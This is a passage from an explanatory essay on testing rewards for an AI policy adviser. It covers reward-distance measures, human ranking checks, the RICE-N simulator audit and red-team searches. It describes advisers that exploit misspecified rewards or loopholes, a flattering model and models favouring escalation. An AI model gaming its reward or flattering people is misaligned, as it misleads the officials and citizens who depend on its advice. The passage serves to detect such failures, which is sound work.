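The game took less than half an hour, and every effect of a rule appeared within a few rounds. Voters can't try two alliances for ten rounds each, and if they voted after a year, they might reward an adviser for putting off problems until the next decade. Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government", and see the method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives.

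The "Habermas machine" from Google DeepMind uses people's judgements to draft a shared position instead of a rule. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements for the group. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from these rankings. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time.

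Such a statement could supply the description that EARS needs, and it would come from real people rather than a simulated stakeholder. But a draft can win agreement by staying vague about the trade-off that an adviser needs it to settle. For example, a group might readily agree that the country should value both its allies and its factories, without saying how to weigh one against the other. The voting rule also has to combine rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it.

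### What preferences leave out

People's preferences between outcomes often depend on their beliefs about cause and effect. In January 2022, fewer than a third of Finns wanted to join NATO. By May, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about three quarters did. Most of those who switched had probably wanted safety all along and changed their minds about how to get it. An adviser trained on the January answers would have given NATO membership too little weight, even though its designers had recorded those answers correctly.

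Designers can partly separate ends from means by describing outcomes more fully. Suppose someone wants a better trade balance only because she thinks it creates jobs. If she compares two outcomes that differ in trade balance and don't mention jobs, the trade balance will get a positive weight. If both outcomes list the same employment, she should be indifferent, and the weight falls to zero. EARS makes many comparisons of this second kind, because its pairs differ in at most two indicators. But this works only if employment is one of the indicators and people believe the figures they are given. The theorem about mistaking means for ends is another reason to show people complete outcomes, because people who see only a short extract may reward a promising position.

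Rewarding an adviser for winning majority votes can also favour policies that harm the group overall. If a tariff gives seven people one coin each and costs three others five coins each, it wins a vote by seven to three, but the group loses eight coins. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the reward, as laws do. Someone outside the vote would have to choose those protections, or the majority could vote them away. *Balancing Act* (2024) makes the choice visible by having a language model propose rewards and a separate component select one using a social welfare function that the user has chosen, such as the total benefit or the benefit to the worst-off group.

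Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the goal at all. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which holds that an AI system should satisfy, as far as possible, the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences if it serves many people. They argue that preferences miss much of what values mean to people, and that a single scale of utility may not fit values that people cannot compare. For example, someone might choose the cheaper of two treaties and still think that it betrays an ally, but a record of her choice would not show that she thought so.

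*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for training language models on preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when the methods are meant to represent many points of view. An AI system advising a minister might use the same weights for years, so assuming that preferences don't change matters more for it than for a survey that researchers repeat every month.

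A defender of preferences can reply that every alternative also needs evidence of what people value, and that people's choices are some of the best evidence. Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence that can mislead outside the situations people had in mind. The reply is stronger if designers treat preferences the same way than if they define the right outcome as whatever scores highest on the fitted weights.

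Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. One standard for a government adviser might be to tell the minister who would lose from each proposal, even if most citizens would rather not hear it. This rule protects a minority without assigning a numerical weight to its losses. But the designers would still have to train the adviser to follow it, and a reward for naming the losers could teach the adviser to produce lists too long for ministers to read.

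## Testing a reward before and after training

The usual way to test a reward is to train an agent on it and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and list its weaknesses. Training takes a lot of computation, and if the agent does badly, the designers can't tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. If the agent does well, the reward may still be wrong. Suppose the public would most like to renew a treaty, could live with suspending it, and would hate to break it. An adviser trained on a reward that ranks renewal first, breaking second and suspension third gives the right advice as long as renewal is possible. If the partner refuses to renew, it recommends breaking the treaty.

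Designers can catch some of these errors by testing the reward itself before training, and others only by testing the adviser afterwards.

### Differences that do not matter

If two teams write rewards for the same adviser, subtracting one team's numbers from the other's would be a poor way for the ministry to measure how much the rewards disagree. If one team's numbers were all double the other's, the difference would be large even though the adviser would behave in the same way under both rewards. The difference would be tiny if both teams used tiny numbers with opposite signs, yet the two rewards would lead to opposite advice.

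The bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell showed to be safe in 1999 also change the numbers without changing the ranking of policies. In this method, called potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 10 while an alliance is in force and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The shaping reward is then 9.5 for forming the alliance, −0.5 for each quarter it continues and −10 for ending it. If the alliance lasts three quarters, the discounted total is 9.5 − 0.475 − 0.451 − 8.574 = 0. An official who read this reward might object to the penalty of 0.5 a quarter for keeping an ally, but the penalty has no effect on the advice. Over a long enough run, shaping changes the total by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting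 situation $s_0$ and so is the same for every policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added bonus changes the best policies for some reward in some environment. A useful measure of the distance between rewards should therefore ignore potential-based shaping and overall scale. It can safely ignore other differences only if it takes the environment into account.

### The distance between two rewards

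Gleave and colleagues designed such a measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It takes the two rewards and a sample of transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the next situation.

1. For each transition, EPIC adds the average reward available from the next situation, multiplied by $\gamma$, and subtracts the average reward available from the current one. It also subtracts $\gamma$ times the overall average. This cancels any shaping.
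2. It calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards across the sample.
3. It converts the correlation into a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In the alliance example, suppose half of the sampled situations include the alliance. The average shaping bonus is then −5.25 for transitions that start with the alliance, 4.75 for those that start without it, and −0.25 overall. The adjusted bonus for forming the alliance is 9.5 − 4.99 − 4.75 + 0.24 = 0, and it is also 0 for the other two transitions.

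EPIC can detect errors that the rollout method misses. In one small grid, two rewards led to the same best route when every move succeeded, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. One reward included a heavy penalty for falling off a cliff, so its best route stayed further from the edge when the agent could slip. Similarly, two trade rewards could lead to the same advice in a simulator where partners never retaliate, and to different advice in one where they might.

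A small distance also limits the loss from training on the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

where $J_A$ is the total discounted reward under $R_A$, $\lVert R_A\rVert$ measures the typical size of that reward, and $K$ grows when the sample neglects transitions that the two policies often make. The bound is loose. If every step earns plus or minus the same amount, two totals can never differ by more than $2\lVert R_A\rVert/(1-\gamma)$. Even with $K$ at its minimum of 1, the bound then adds information only if $D$ is below 1/8, which takes a correlation of about 0.97.

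The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on the sample used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that matched the true one almost everywhere but gave a higher reward for reaching a "mirage" on the wrong side of a wall. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on a sample of random moves and 0.00005 on a sample of expert moves, because neither sample included moves near the mirage. An agent trained on this reward scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. A sample that mixed random and expert moves gave a distance of 0.397. A ministry that sampled only its own past decisions could miss a similar error, because its officials have probably never tried the strange policies that a trained adviser might find.

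### Adding a model of the environment

EPIC pairs situations at random when it calculates its averages, so it also uses the reward for impossible transitions, such as a country going from free trade to total embargo and back within a day. A formula still gives a definite reward for these transitions, but a reward model trained on real examples gives an arbitrary one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next situations from a model of the environment.

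One test used a reward that was equivalent to the true one for possible transitions and random for impossible ones. Agents trained on it did well. DARD gave it a distance of 0 from the true reward, while EPIC gave more than 0.6 in one of the two tasks. In a test with a simulated robot arm, EPIC put a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true one than a reward learned from numerical scores, although the first led to an average result of 32.8 and the second to 82.3. DARD ranked the two correctly.

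DARD works only if its model is and remains accurate, which is hard to achieve when modelling how foreign governments behave. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward. An alliance score that barely changes from one quarter to the next might cause this problem.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of measures that also ignore how a reward varies across possible outcomes if its average stays the same. For example, if a proposal succeeds half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 5 either way, so the two rewards rank policies identically. To compare two rewards, STARC replaces each with its average over the possible next situations, removes shaping using any fixed policy's expected future rewards, rescales the results, and measures the distance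 between them.

The guarantee is stronger than EPIC's. Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the proxy, with totals $J_1$ and $J_2$. If the proxy rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $U$ is a constant for the given environment. This covers every pair of policies and expresses the loss as a share of what any policy could gain or lose. EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward numbers, which can be huge even when policies hardly differ. STARC also has a lower bound, so a large distance means that some change of policy that the proxy favours really would do damage. Geometrically, it is closely related to the angle between proxy and goal that Karwowski and colleagues used in their rule for stopping training.

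The last column of the table gives the correlation between each measure and the loss from optimising the wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues calculated these correlations from 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Proven limit on the loss | Correlation with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale and shaping | Upper limit, relative to the size of the reward | 0.778 |
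| DARD | Scale and shaping | None | 0.782 |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, and how reward is spread over chance outcomes | Upper and lower limits, relative to the possible gain | 0.856 |

These environments had only 32 situations. In a larger task with a robot arm, the researchers had to estimate the STARC distance by sampling. The estimates were 0.90 for an equivalent reward (whose true distance is 0), 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. They ranked the three rewards correctly, so a ministry could use such estimates to compare candidates, but not to decide that a reward was close enough. Skalse and colleagues leave environments with several agents to future work, although an adviser on alliances would work in such an environment.

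All three measures need a second reward to compare with the first, and the designers don't have the true reward. They can still measure how far a hand-written reward is from one fitted to citizens' choices, or whether exporters and people near the border want different rewards or express the same one with different numbers. They can also check that a small edit to a reward changed it only slightly. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and trusting the largest group that agree. This seems reasonable for random errors, but models trained on the same survey will agree about whatever the survey left out.

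### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

A designer without a second reward can ask someone to rank a few outcomes and see whether the reward ranks them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders, $X_0$ the number tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this coefficient to score EARS.

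The paper's example is a self-driving car that earns 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option is a risky drive that arrives nine times out of ten and crashes once, which earns 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks the options as safe arrival, risky drive, parked, crash. Most people would rather stay parked than take a 10% risk of a crash. They disagree with the reward on one of the six pairs, so

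$$\sigma = \frac{5-1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

If the designer raised the penalty for a crash to 90, the risky drive would average 0 and tie with staying parked. The coefficient would then be $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.91$. Any larger penalty would make the coefficient 1.

A much worse error than this one can also produce a score of 0.67. Suppose a minister ranks twelve outcomes and puts war last. A reward that ranks war first but orders the other eleven correctly disagrees with her on 11 of the 66 pairs, so it scores 0.67 too, yet an adviser trained on it would try to start a war. The coefficient weights every pair equally, while training pushes the adviser towards the outcomes the reward ranks highest. Anyone using the coefficient should also check which outcomes the reward ranks first.

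Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had worked with or studied reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent on a small grid has to find food and water, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants received an expert's ranking of 12 runs and chose between pairs of rewards. Given only the two formulas and the ranked runs, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance. With the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time and rated their mental workload at 2.0 instead of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

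This is good evidence that even specialists misjudge rewards when they read the formulas. It is weaker evidence for the coefficient, because the ranking did not come from a real expert. The researchers generated it from the same measure they later used to decide which reward was better, so it could not be wrong. A minister's ranking could contain mistakes, and the study did not count the time needed to produce one.

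In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants used the coefficient to tune a reward by hand. Their agents succeeded more often and the participants' workload fell by 30%, but they still revised their designs 40 times. Revising so often against one fixed ranking could turn the coefficient itself into a target. If the ranking covers only a few outcomes, a designer may find weights that reproduce it by chance. Testing the final weights on ranked outcomes held back until the end would show whether this had happened.

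The choice of outcomes matters as much as their number. In the food and water task, 12 varied runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. The researchers took the runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, because a set of similar runs can't reveal errors in how the reward scores other kinds of run. All the runs should also start from the same situation, since otherwise reward shaping can change how they rank.

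### Eight questions about a formula

Some errors are visible in the reward formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight sanity checks, which the table adapts to a trade adviser. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Question for a trade adviser |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a method, such as signing agreements, as well as for results? |
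| Order of preference | Does a recession with a small deficit outrank a boom with a large one? |
| Tolerance of risk | How much extra surplus would make up for one broken alliance? |
| Loopholes | Does the reward pay for goods that merely arrive through a third country? |
| Missing goals | Are jobs, prices or allies' reactions absent? |
| Double counting | Does the trade balance also enter through growth, as it does in *TradeWar*? |
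| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the weights until the advice looked right? |
| Incomplete description | Have they written down the discount factor, the length of a step and when a run ends? |

Simple arithmetic can answer the question about risk. Suppose the reward gives 1 point a quarter for each 1% of GDP in the trade surplus and subtracts 20 when an alliance breaks. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent increase in the surplus of 1% of GDP is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ points, which equals the penalty for breaking the alliance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same increase is worth 100 points, so the adviser would give up the alliance for any permanent gain of more than 0.2% of GDP. It would accept a 10% risk of a break for a permanent gain of more than 0.02%. A minister who approved the 20-point penalty can judge whether that gain is worth the risk, even if she has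 never heard of a discount factor.

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 published studies of self-driving cars. Most, and in some cases all, of the rewards failed the tests in the first three checks. At least 13 of the studies rewarded heuristics for good driving, such as staying in lane, instead of its results. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Giving a policy adviser points for signed trade agreements would be the same kind of mistake.

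The checks require few resources, but some are hard to complete. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can work out by hand every undesirable behaviour a reward might encourage in a task as complex as driving. A trade ministry can't find every loophole by hand either, so it needs a simulator to look for them.

### The audit of RICE-N

RICE-N, the simulator in which regions negotiate over climate and trade, is a good example of what inspecting a reward can miss. Its reward depends on what people consume, so trade should matter only as a means to consumption. Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023) took part in a competition based on RICE-N and reported in *AI4GCC* that trade did not work as the simulator's designers intended.

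They first ran all 100,000 combinations of actions in a version of the simulator with five types of action and ten levels of each. Every region took the same actions throughout. The competition scored each run on a climate index and an economic index, and the 100,000 runs produced only 100 distinct pairs of scores. The savings rate and the rate of emission cuts changed the scores, but imports, exports and tariffs had no effect on either index.

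This search could not show what happens when one region treats another differently, so the team tested that separately. They chose a region at random, had every other region charge it a fixed tariff, and compared its reward with that of a region that faced no tariffs and one that faced tariffs chosen by the trained agents. They tried three tariff levels, including the highest, and ran each case 1,000 times. The tariffs made no significant difference to the reward. In a second test with a high volume of trade, the targeted region's reward did not change, while the region that imposed the tariff lost between 0.02% and 6.5% of its reward.

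The cause is how the simulator counts exports. When a region exports 100 units and the buyer charges a 20% tariff, the buyer's people consume 80 units, but the exporter gives up 100 with or without the tariff, so the tariff does not hurt the exporter. RICE-N's designers had proposed tariffs to punish regions that cut emissions too little, but that could not work in this version.

A region could not threaten another by closing its market either, because ending trade raised every region's reward. Rewards were between 1% and 2,322% higher with no trade than with forced maximum trade. The researchers suggest that the formula favours home-made goods, so imports do not make up for what a region loses by exporting. The largest figure is a change in utility, and does not mean that people would consume 24 times as much. An agent trained in this simulator to advise on trade would learn to recommend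 as little of it as possible.

Climate damage also had little influence. Without any emission cuts, it reduced output by about 8.5% by the end of a normal run. Extending the runs to 200 and then 300 years raised the damage to about 13% and 22%, but the trained regions did not cut emissions any more than before. Discounting may partly explain this, because a loss two centuries away adds very little to the total.

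The researchers found another flaw in how the simulator enforces agreements. A region must honour the most demanding proposal it has accepted, and the simulator removes any action that falls short. With 27 regions, about 54 proposals can affect each one. If a region accepted half of these at random, and the proposed rates were spread evenly over ten levels, there would be a 94% chance that at least one required the highest level. Random negotiators therefore end up with ambitious climate policies. The negotiation method supplied with the competition scored better after one episode of training than after extensive training. Temperatures rose less with negotiation than without it in the original study by Zhang and colleagues, and this flaw may explain that result better than anything the regions learned.

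The team then used the flaw to compete, entering three versions of the negotiation method, each trained for a single episode. One bound regions to their highest accepted savings rate, one to their highest accepted emission cuts, and one to both. The researchers admitted this was against the spirit of the competition, but noted that the organisers had described this track as purely a matter of optimising the metric. This is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart, with people rather than an agent exploiting the score.

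Renting and colleagues proposed several repairs. The simulator could charge exporters for goods that go unconsumed because of tariffs, so that a tariff would hurt its target. It could give importing governments the tariff revenue, which it calculates but never uses. A large penalty for passing a certain temperature could make climate damage affect the agents' behavior. Each change would need its own audit, because the original trade formula had also looked sensible.

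### Searching for outcomes that score too well

The audit worked partly because the researchers held each region's actions fixed. If the regions could choose new actions at each of 20 steps, even identical regions would have $10^{100}$ possible plans, far too many to run. A red team, a group that tries to make the system fail, can instead train a second agent to search for failures. This agent's goal is to make another quantity, such as employment, as low as possible while keeping the adviser's reward above some level. The team then gets a list of simulated histories that look bad despite their high reward.

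If the reward were based only on the trade balance, the search would probably soon return a recession. An official can recognise this as a failure without being able to write a better formula. The designers can then change the reward and run the search again. But if the search finds nothing, they have learned only that this agent found no failure in this simulator.

The designers also have to name the quantity that the search should make worse, and they could start with indicators that the reward leaves out. If the adviser earns reward for the trade balance and employment, they might record real wages, food prices and the number of suppliers of critical minerals. It also helps to track these held-out indicators throughout training, because one early reading may be falsely reassuring, as in the example of the government that moves money out of its alliance. If real wages start to fall while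 the reward keeps rising, the designers have a reason to stop training and investigate.

A held-out indicator must differ in kind from the reward. OpenAI's user trial of its flattering model did not meet this condition. The indicator also loses its independence once the designers use it to choose between advisers. If they train ten advisers and keep the one with the best real wages, regressional Goodhart applies, and that adviser's advantage will probably be smaller in a new set of runs. Designers who repeat this many times are in effect rewarding the advisers for real wages. They can limit the problem by leaving at least one indicator unexamined until the final decision.

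### Records and test questions

Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a "reward report" for each system. The report states what the system optimises, why its designers chose that goal and what they assumed, and the developers update it as the system and its surroundings change. For a trade adviser, it might record who set the weight on the alliance, which indicators the reward omits, and what result would lead the ministry to withdraw the adviser. An auditor could then compare the stated purpose with the reward formula and with later events.

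A report makes a questionable choice easier to find, but doesn't show that it is wrong. RICE-N's formulas were public, but it took experiments to show that tariffs had no effect on their targets. Reports may be most useful after a change of government or staff, when nobody remembers that a weight was a guess.

If the adviser is a language model, the ministry can also question it directly. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS gave seven language models 400 scenarios written by experts, covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain.

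Developers have since released newer models, so this ranking is weak evidence about the ones a ministry would buy today, but the ministry could ask them similar questions. Such a test can reveal a tendency that no one intended, whatever part of training produced it. It does not show which tendency is right, since escalation is sometimes the better choice. Each scenario also requires only one decision, so a model could answer all of them sensibly and still give harmful advice over a series of meetings. If the questions are public, a later model may have seen them in training.

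### Independent evidence about values

Each of these checks compares the reward, or the adviser trained on it, with something outside the reward. EPIC and STARC need a second reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs a person's ranking. The sanity checks need someone to say how much an alliance is worth, and a red-team search needs someone to say what counts as a bad outcome.

No test that examines only the reward, the simulator and the adviser can show whether the reward matches what people want. Suppose two countries have identical economies and identical trade advisers. People in the first want a trade surplus for its own sake, while people in the second want it only for the jobs it brings. Any such test must give the same result in both countries, although the reward is right in one and wrong in the other.

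Consistency tests come closest to working without knowledge of what the public wants. A designer can use them to find out that a formula counts growth twice, or that a model's advice changes with the name of the country. But whether the inconsistency is a fault depends on people's values. Counting growth twice may be a deliberate way of giving it more weight, and a government may have good reasons to treat an ally differently from a rival.

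Testing a reward is easier for people than writing one. A minister who couldn't choose the weights can still say that she would rather have no treaty than a 10% risk of losing an ally. Her answer is useful only if she would notice the problem. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that their coefficient can mislead designers when the ranking does not reflect what the person believes.

It also matters who ranks the outcomes. Suppose the group that writes the reward and the group that checks it each have a 30% chance of overlooking some harm. If their oversights are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they work in the same office and think alike, both could miss it as much as 30% of the time, and the reward would still agree perfectly with the checkers' ranking. A ministry would therefore probably learn more from a dozen outcomes ranked by outsiders, including some who expect to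 lose from its policies, than from hundreds ranked by the officials who wrote the reward.
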